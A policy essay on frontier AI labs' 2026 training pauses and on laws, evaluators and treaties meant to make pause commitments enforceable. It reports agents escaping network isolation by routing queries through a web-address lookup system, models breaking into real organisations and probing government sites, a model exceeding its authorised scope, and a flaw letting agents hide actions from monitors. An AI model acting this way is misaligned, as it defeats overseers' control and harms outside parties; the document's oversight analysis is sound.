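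Anthropic's own summer pause became public on 31 August. The company wrote that it had halted external hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run was looking for information about the writer of a blog post. OpenAI had meant to cut it off from the live internet, but the agent found that the system for looking up web addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to pass questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that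 the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It decided never to resume training the model involved.

OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites that summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

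OpenAI had promised to keep its September pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its systems further. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and faulty settings in OpenAI's own services. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in the headline run from the incident on 20 September, so the wider pause, which began later, may have been shorter.

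The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, largely because it was better at staying within scope.

Anthropic's delay was the longest with a stated date. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no particular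 incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei considered six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Few of the pauses followed a written trigger

Only OpenAI's measures on Astra can be traced to a threshold that a company had published in advance. In the other cases, managers reacted to an incident or a test result, or decided they wanted higher standards.

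OpenAI later said the summer pause put "into action" its commitment to respond appropriately, by slowing or stopping if necessary, whenever it found that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. Since OpenAI decides what is unacceptable, outsiders could not have used this promise to predict the July pause, or to object if the company had not paused.

The September case comes closest to a trigger based on a failed safety case. OpenAI had written down what had to be true for the training to be safe, and one of those assumptions turned out to be false. That made the problem much harder to dismiss than an ambiguous score on a biology test. But the published account doesn't suggest that the failure automatically required a wider pause. OpenAI "subsequently decided" to impose one.

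OpenAI also had a smaller if-then commitment, which it may have missed on 20 September. Its August post said that when monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The run that day was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed. A drill might have exposed the confusion earlier.

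Companies had made few firm promises to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

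Four companies had the highest score on commitments to halt development, 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or below. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pauses, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. These results describe the frameworks before Anthropic removed its pause pledge.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues caution that this may differ from what they do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work several times when no published term clearly required it, but OpenAI also did less than its most explicit term appeared to require. A low score therefore does not reliably indicate whether a company will ever pause, but it does mean that outsiders have little basis for predicting when it will.

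### What short pauses show about longer ones

The pauses suggest that a company can halt work on its own despite competition. OpenAI stopped important training twice in about three months, and Anthropic postponed a major model, without waiting for an agreement. Staff learned how to stop, check and restart jobs. Each company also had to determine which work it could safely continue, which is part of preparing for a longer pause.

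Anthropic's investors did not seem alarmed either. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, only 11 days after it had listed them. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news or to the rest of the announcement, a long essay that also proposed new laws. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down for safety.

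But none of the 2026 pauses forced a company to choose between pausing and keeping its lead. Those with a known length lasted between 11 days and about two months, well within the time a leading company can stop without losing its place. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half the lead. Pausing for the eight months it takes to build the safeguards in the earlier example would leave the company five months behind if its competitor kept going.

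Most of the pauses also left other routes to progress open. OpenAI continued some training and research during its summer pause. Anthropic's delay applied to pretraining, and a company can improve its existing models by other means while it waits. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much improvement as 12 weeks did the year before. A delay therefore loses more progress than its length suggests, but a company that keeps working on other things loses only part of that progress.

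The kind of problem also mattered. OpenAI's two training pauses mainly dealt with weak isolation and monitoring, which engineers could repair in weeks. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a gap in the basic science of safety, since the model itself did not reliably stay within its limits. It had no new release date, but OpenAI could accept an open-ended delay more easily because it already had the original Astra to sell.

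Neither company presented its pauses as the start of a longer halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted the industry to slow down instead. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that a company can tolerate short halts when it chooses the scope and the end date. It is still unclear whether either company would accept a halt that lasted longer than its lead.

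### Checking a pause from outside

Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pretraining for its next model, but it had never published the original start date. A sceptic can object that outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic changed its schedule or only described the existing one as a delay. If the chips or the training data were not going to be ready until January anyway, Anthropic could have announced the same six-week delay without giving anything up. No public evidence shows that this happened or rules it out.

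OpenAI's pauses raise a similar timing problem. When OpenAI announced the two-week summer pause on 18 August, it described the pause in the past tense. It disclosed the October restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. During those three weeks, a competitor that had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did could have kept its models idle unnecessarily.

Outsiders also have trouble judging whether a pause achieved its purpose. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production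 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic has a partial answer because its shares now trade publicly. US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to them, and the date of the next model plausibly matters. If Anthropic had invented the delay, shareholders could sue, and internal planning documents could come out in court. That gives Amodei's announcement more backing than a promise in a voluntary policy. But the law covers false statements and does not require a company to publish its training schedule. It would also help little if Anthropic had planned for the November date but was unlikely to meet it, since the announcement could still be true.

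Someone with access to the original plan could settle the question much more directly, for instance one of the outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to place inside the company. A company could also record its planned start date with an auditor before it has any reason to change the date. Anthropic has now published one such date, so if it extends the delay in January, outsiders can see by how much.

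## Making withdrawal costly through law, outside evaluators and shared standards

If an auditor had recorded Anthropic's original start date, the public could find out whether the company delayed its model. But a company caught breaking a promise loses little unless someone can penalize it. In the game between two developers, each would pause only if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeded what it would gain by continuing. A penalty also achieves little if the company can rewrite the promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did.

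As of December 2026, five mechanisms put some pressure on AI companies to keep their commitments. They differ in who can detect a breach, who can act on it, what the company loses, and how easily the company can change the commitment.

| Device | Who can detect a breach | Who can act | What the company can lose | How it can change the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff with whistleblower protection, and the state through incident reports | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
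| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | The Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and access to the EU market | Update its own framework, though the Act still applies |
| US securities law, for listed companies | Shareholders and regulators | Shareholders and regulators, in court | Damages and fines for misleading statements | Announce a new plan |
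| The White House accord | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | A committee of the company's own board | Reputation | Stop following it |
| Evaluators working inside the company | The evaluators | Mainly the company | Reputation, if the evaluators may publish | End or narrow their access |

### Duties to publish and duties to stop

SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of compute. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company includes it in the framework. If a company's framework said it would pause at a certain threshold and it kept training, the attorney general could sue.

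But no company has to promise a pause, and one that does can legally avoid an expensive pause by amending its framework beforehand and publishing its reasons. Enforceable promises may also make companies more cautious about what they write down. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and continued to describe its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. It withdrew the pause pledge from that policy less than two months after the law took effect.

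The fines are also small. In August 2026, Anthropic was taking in $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes. SB 53 therefore works mainly by making a breach public and giving a prosecutor a reason to investigate.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar pattern. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the text closer to California's, which removed the ban but kept the duty to publish.

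The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model. The code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must stop until they have reduced the risks, for instance by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model. However, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, but they must then show that they meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

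Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can question a company, test its models, fine it, and require it to restrict or recall a model in the EU. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, the largest fine would be nearly $2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected a three-month pause to cost more than that might still risk the fine, especially if it thought the Commission was unlikely to notice. The possibility of losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

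In the game, the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, so even a heavy fine is a weak deterrent if the Commission is unlikely to learn of a violation. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that this duty depends on a single definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and the institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

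### What a listed company tells its investors

Anthropic disclosed its delay in a legal document before Amodei announced it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, found the disclosure among the risk factors in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. The company wrote that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. Because a false prospectus carries legal risk, the blogger believes that Anthropic did reschedule something.

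A company can also use a prospectus to disclaim a promise. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus said Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". An investor who bought shares expecting a slowdown would have a weak case if the company did not slow down.

Legal risk also discourages companies from publishing useful information. After its share sale, Anthropic was in a restricted period until 14 December, and Mowshowitz thought it might be unable to release new measurements of its models before then. Shareholders could ask why an important number was missing from the prospectus. Securities law may therefore lead a company to say less, even though it makes what the company does say more believable.

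### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

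The accord is not legally enforceable, has no capability thresholds and does not say when a company should stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could pass six different audits. Microsoft's chief executive and the heads of several other technology companies attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

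The agreement may still be a useful starting point. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. An outside auditor reporting to the board would also have caught some of the problems described earlier, such as OpenAI staff being unsure whether a training run should have stopped automatically. But an auditor can only check whether a company followed the controls it chose.

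### Evaluators with employee-like access

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a closer form of inspection, in which each frontier company would give a team from an outside body such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others, and agreed in October to an assessment by METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

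An evaluator working inside the company can learn things that no published report would reveal. They can read the original training schedule, notice that a supposedly paused run is still using chips, and ask the engineers why. This raises the chance of detection, which was the weakest part of the European system.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business. Anthropic invited its evaluators and can choose others next time, so they might soften a report to keep their access. METR did publish its finding about the faster progress of Anthropic's models, which the company might have preferred to keep quiet, but the public version was redacted, so outsiders still depended on what Anthropic was willing to disclose.

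Amodei now wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company. A company could then no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting them, and being open would put it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to be equally open.

### Amodei's outline for a law

In the November essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei outlined five principles for a US law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes how they would work. The law would cover only frontier companies, which would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and before releasing one. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, hacking,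 loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

The pacing principle is an if-then commitment that a developer could not withdraw. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for the thresholds. Anthropic could amend its own policy in a board meeting, but a company that wanted to change one of the agency's thresholds would have to persuade the agency, competing with everyone else who wanted to influence the decision.

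The outline also preserves other ways of punishing a careless company. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, and thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own.

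These details matter because a federal law could easily leave companies with fewer obligations than before. OpenAI had published its own blueprint in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption, under which federal law overrides state law, far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would carry out assessments. If Congress adopted preemption first and left the rest for later, SB 53 might lose its force before anything replaced it.

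### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. Under his proposal, a company that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. People would study the new model during that period, which a qualified agency could extend.

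The main advantage of a wait is that nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. A threshold for automated AI research requires someone to decide whether AI has, for instance, doubled the rate of progress, and Anthropic has already had to revise its wording on this twice. A wait runs from one date to another, so an evaluator with access to the company's logs can check whether staff used the model for forbidden work before the period ended.

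A wait also restrains fast progress more than slow progress. Suppose each new model does all the work of building its successor and can't start until the wait is over. The table shows how many generations of models a company could then produce in a year.

| Time needed to build the successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
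| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

When a company takes 180 days to develop each model, a two-week wait hardly matters. If AI cut that work to one day, a 90-day wait would still limit the company to four generations a year, and nobody would first have to notice and prove that development had sped up. A 14-day wait would allow about 24. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, four generations would multiply capability by 16, and 24 would multiply it by nearly 17 million.

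The real effect would be smaller than the table shows, because the company could keep working with older models during the wait. Gan's 21-month lag on research models is the same idea with a much longer wait, and it too helps only if safety researchers learn something in the extra time.

Some disputes about measurement would also remain. Someone has to decide whether a model is capable enough for the wait to apply, and a company might release many small updates and claim that none of them qualified. Applying the wait to every new model would prevent this but would delay harmless ones. The exemption for safety work is also a weakness. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

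Anthropic has chosen a 14-day wait for its own version and may lengthen it. Reports differ on whether the rule is already in force. Reuters, in the Straits Times article, wrote on 30 November that the company "will adopt" the wait, while Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a less reliable source, wrote that Anthropic "now bars" new frontier models from such research. The safest reading is that Anthropic has announced the rule and intends to apply it to each new model that advances the frontier. Nothing outside the company requires it to do so, and Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop this one without breaking a promise.

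### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that these limits could move as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

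OpenAI cited its September pause as a reason for shared standards. It wrote that it had stopped training "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies were working to comparable standards. Anthropic had responded to the same problem in February by giving up its promise to pause. OpenAI instead asked its rivals to accept the same limits.

The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

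log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in the text

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he published the company's scores. The third column converts the scores into a typical probability for the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

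| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but probably further transformative abilities |

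Pachocki argues that ordinary tests go out of date while this measure stays informative, and that it can reveal progress before anyone knows what new abilities will follow. He thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, not to be crossed until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

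That first test would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on programs that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI finds models harder to monitor as they become more capable, and Pachocki suggests a successor to these programs as one suitable milestone. Monitorability is a good condition because if monitoring fails, a company may also be unable to tell whether its other safeguards are working.

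### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki himself lists four problems with the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. A score does not correspond to any particular task, dangerous or otherwise. The measure also misses improvements made outside pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is inherently unpredictable.

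The most serious problem with a perplexity limit is that perplexity misses some improvements in capability. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though the newer model was far more capable. A limit set somewhat below GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. Developers that reached the limit could also keep improving their models without crossing it by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity. This would help, but it would also bring back the ambiguous results that a common measure was meant to avoid.

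It is hard to decide how far apart to set the limits because the lowest possible score is unknown. If it is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 38 percent of the remaining gap. If it is 0.66, the same step closes 60 percent. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger jumps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would permit increasingly large jumps.

Companies can solve the comparison problem more easily. Suppose two equally good models each total 200 on the −ln(p) scale for the same passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, it scores 0.8 per token. If the other splits it into 200, it scores 1.0 and looks worse. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives both the same score, and Microsoft's head of AI has suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft also used OpenAI's test text with permission, split it the same way, and reported 0.819 for its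 own MAI-2 Base model, so the two companies' scores are directly comparable.

Someone independent would still have to run the test. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify them. A developer close to a limit would also want a high perplexity, rather than the low one it would want for advertising, and might choose a test text that its model predicts badly.

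Neither OpenAI text gives a number for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Pachocki did not specify the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The later proposal from Altman and Brockman also leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have. It is a proposal to negotiate an if-then commitment, and it still lacks the terms that would deter a company from breaking one. Publishing the scores was still a real step because it gave competitors usable information about OpenAI's progress.

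### Whether rivals may legally agree to pause

An agreement among all developers not to cross a common limit may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the same form as an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

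He applies this to the most developed scheme of its kind, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are notified and pause work on similar models while researchers investigate and reduce the danger. Everyone resumes once models meet agreed safety thresholds. These shared thresholds would fill the gap left by each company having its own.

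The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk, but rivals may carry on. If they sign a formal agreement to pause, a court could treat it as illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

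A joint pause depends on promises, notification, monitoring and penalties for defection, but an antitrust prosecutor would use these same things to prove an agreement. Arguing that the pause protects the public might not help. In 1978 an engineering society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was needed for safety, and the court called that defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

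Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, allows that a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general whom a friendly federal government could not restrain. Felstead argues that fear of these consequences can prevent cooperation even when it would be legal. The White House accord is not a law, so it gives the companies no protection. Its signatories can probably discuss testing methods fairly safely, but a promise to stop at an agreed perplexity score would be much riskier.

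Companies can also use the law as an excuse for not pausing. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". As long as an agreement might be illegal, a company can say it is willing to pause without having to show that it means it.

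New guidance could remove some of the doubt. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on safety. Felstead thinks legislation would be the cleanest solution but is unlikely soon. If Congress required every developer to stop at a given threshold, the companies would not need an agreement to do so. Amodei's pacing principle would have this effect.

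### Objections to giving a regulator the power to stop a model

One objection is that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules for companies with many lawyers would let the incumbents "close the club behind them". Amodei's outline partly answers this objection by exempting smaller companies. But a start-up would come under the rules as soon as it reached the frontier, just when it began to threaten the incumbents. A wait that applies to everyone also tends to keep the leader ahead. The danger of regulatory capture is probably greatest where the law is vague, because companies with more lawyers and technical staff will have more influence over how officials fill the gaps.

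Le Pogam also objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government could use this power to punish a company that criticised it, or to extract favours in return for approval. Legislators could reduce this risk by publishing the thresholds in advance, limiting how long each order lasts and allowing quick appeals to a court. The fixed wait leaves less room for favouritism than a judgement about unacceptable risk, although an agency that can extend the wait regains some discretion. These safeguards would also slow the regulator, and a six-month appeal is of little use if AI capability doubles in four months.

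Other critics think the proposals would stop too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expected that Amodei's plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's requests but thinks even the best practices Anthropic is encouraging are woefully inadequate.

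The critics are right that Amodei's outline guarantees very little so far. An agency could set the thresholds so high that no company reached them, or accept weak evidence that safety had kept pace. A permanent ban would leave less to an agency's later judgement about safeguards, but it would also need a threshold for which AI is too powerful and a way to test for it. Either law would bind only companies within US jurisdiction.

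## Conditional agreements between states

If Congress made American companies stop at a threshold, Chinese developers could still pass it, and the US government would soon come under pressure to lift the limit. The two countries could avoid this by agreeing in advance that both will stop at the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts wanted a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which each country accepts limits and can check that the other observes them.

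In a conditional agreement between states, some duties would start on signature and others only if a trigger were met. Suppose the US and China signed one in 2027. Each would immediately declare its large AI data centres, start reporting serious incidents and let the other's inspectors practise at a few sites, but neither would have to slow its AI development. If the trigger were met, both would have to halt training runs above a certain size. The agreement would define the trigger, for instance a model that can do a top laboratory's research without human help, and specify who may declare that a developer has built one. After that declaration, each government would have a fixed number of days to make its own developers comply, and foreign inspectors would visit the data centres to confirm the halt.

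A government can keep this promise only if it has the legal power to shut down a training run, so each country would need a domestic law in place before the trigger is met. Without one, a president who wanted to honour the agreement would have to ask the legislature for new powers during an emergency.

In a framework convention, states first agree on aims and institutions, then negotiate detailed obligations in later protocols. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission targets, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005. An AI agreement that left the response to a later protocol could take just as long, so the signatories would need to settle at the start what they must do once the agreed condition is met.

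### Two draft treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and combines parts of them into a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would apply to any model, military or civilian, trained with more than a set amount of compute. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. Government AI safety institutes would test the model during development, with access to its internal workings, and could demand a safety case. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure the developer paused work on the model.

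The pause therefore does not begin until an institute makes that finding. Scholefield and colleagues leave the institutes to set the compute threshold, and the thresholds in the proposals they review differ by a factor of ten thousand. The institutes would also judge which risks are unacceptable. For security reasons, an institute might be able to examine closely only the models built in its own country, and other states would have to accept its results. In that case, an American institute would decide whether an American company had to stop, and a government that wanted its companies to continue could pressure its own institute.

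The treaty also pauses only the model that failed its audit. A foreign competitor could continue with a similar model until that one failed too, so a state that enforced the treaty honestly might still fall behind.

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI drafted a much stricter text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their agreement would restrict development immediately, without waiting for a trigger. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and supervision. Some open models of 2025 exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing AI, but governments would forbid research that led towards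 superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a halt | An AI safety institute finds a model's risk unacceptable | None, since the halt starts when the agreement does |
| Response | The state makes the developer pause that model | All states ban training above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research |
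| Who decides | A network of national AI safety institutes | An executive council, at first only the US and China |
| Verification | Trade and financial records, remote sensing, inspections and, after more research, devices in chips | Similar methods, plus a search for existing chips, inspectors stationed at data centres and interviews with researchers |
| Enforcement | Each state stops its own developers, and trade and shared benefits reward membership | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects |
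| End of the halt | Not specified | When developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades |

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement that avoids any argument over whether a trigger has been met. They reason that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. But governments would have to give up something now, so sceptics who would sign a conditional promise because they expect never to have to keep it would refuse to sign this one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They also list drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the US lead, and the risk that inspections leak secrets.

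The MIRI draft is meant to be ready when leaders are willing to adopt it, and it proposes reaching the full agreement in stages. Governments could combine it with the Conditional AI Safety Treaty by starting the MIRI draft's chip counts and inspections now and delaying its training ban until a trigger is met. That trigger would need to apply to every country at once, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no such trigger.

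### What inspectors would have to check

Both drafts rely on chips because people can count them. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible way to check on the chips, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices built into the hardware.

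| What to check | Methods that exist | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Sales reports, customs and financial records | An international register that follows each chip |
| Chips already sold | Declarations, intelligence work, whistleblowers | A reliable count |
| Large clusters | Satellite and infrared images, electricity data, inspections | A dependable way to find small or well-hidden sites |
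| Training runs | Reports from cloud companies, inspectors on site | Tamper-resistant devices that show what a chip is doing |
| Research into better methods | Interviews, whistleblowers | A reliable way to monitor work that needs few chips |

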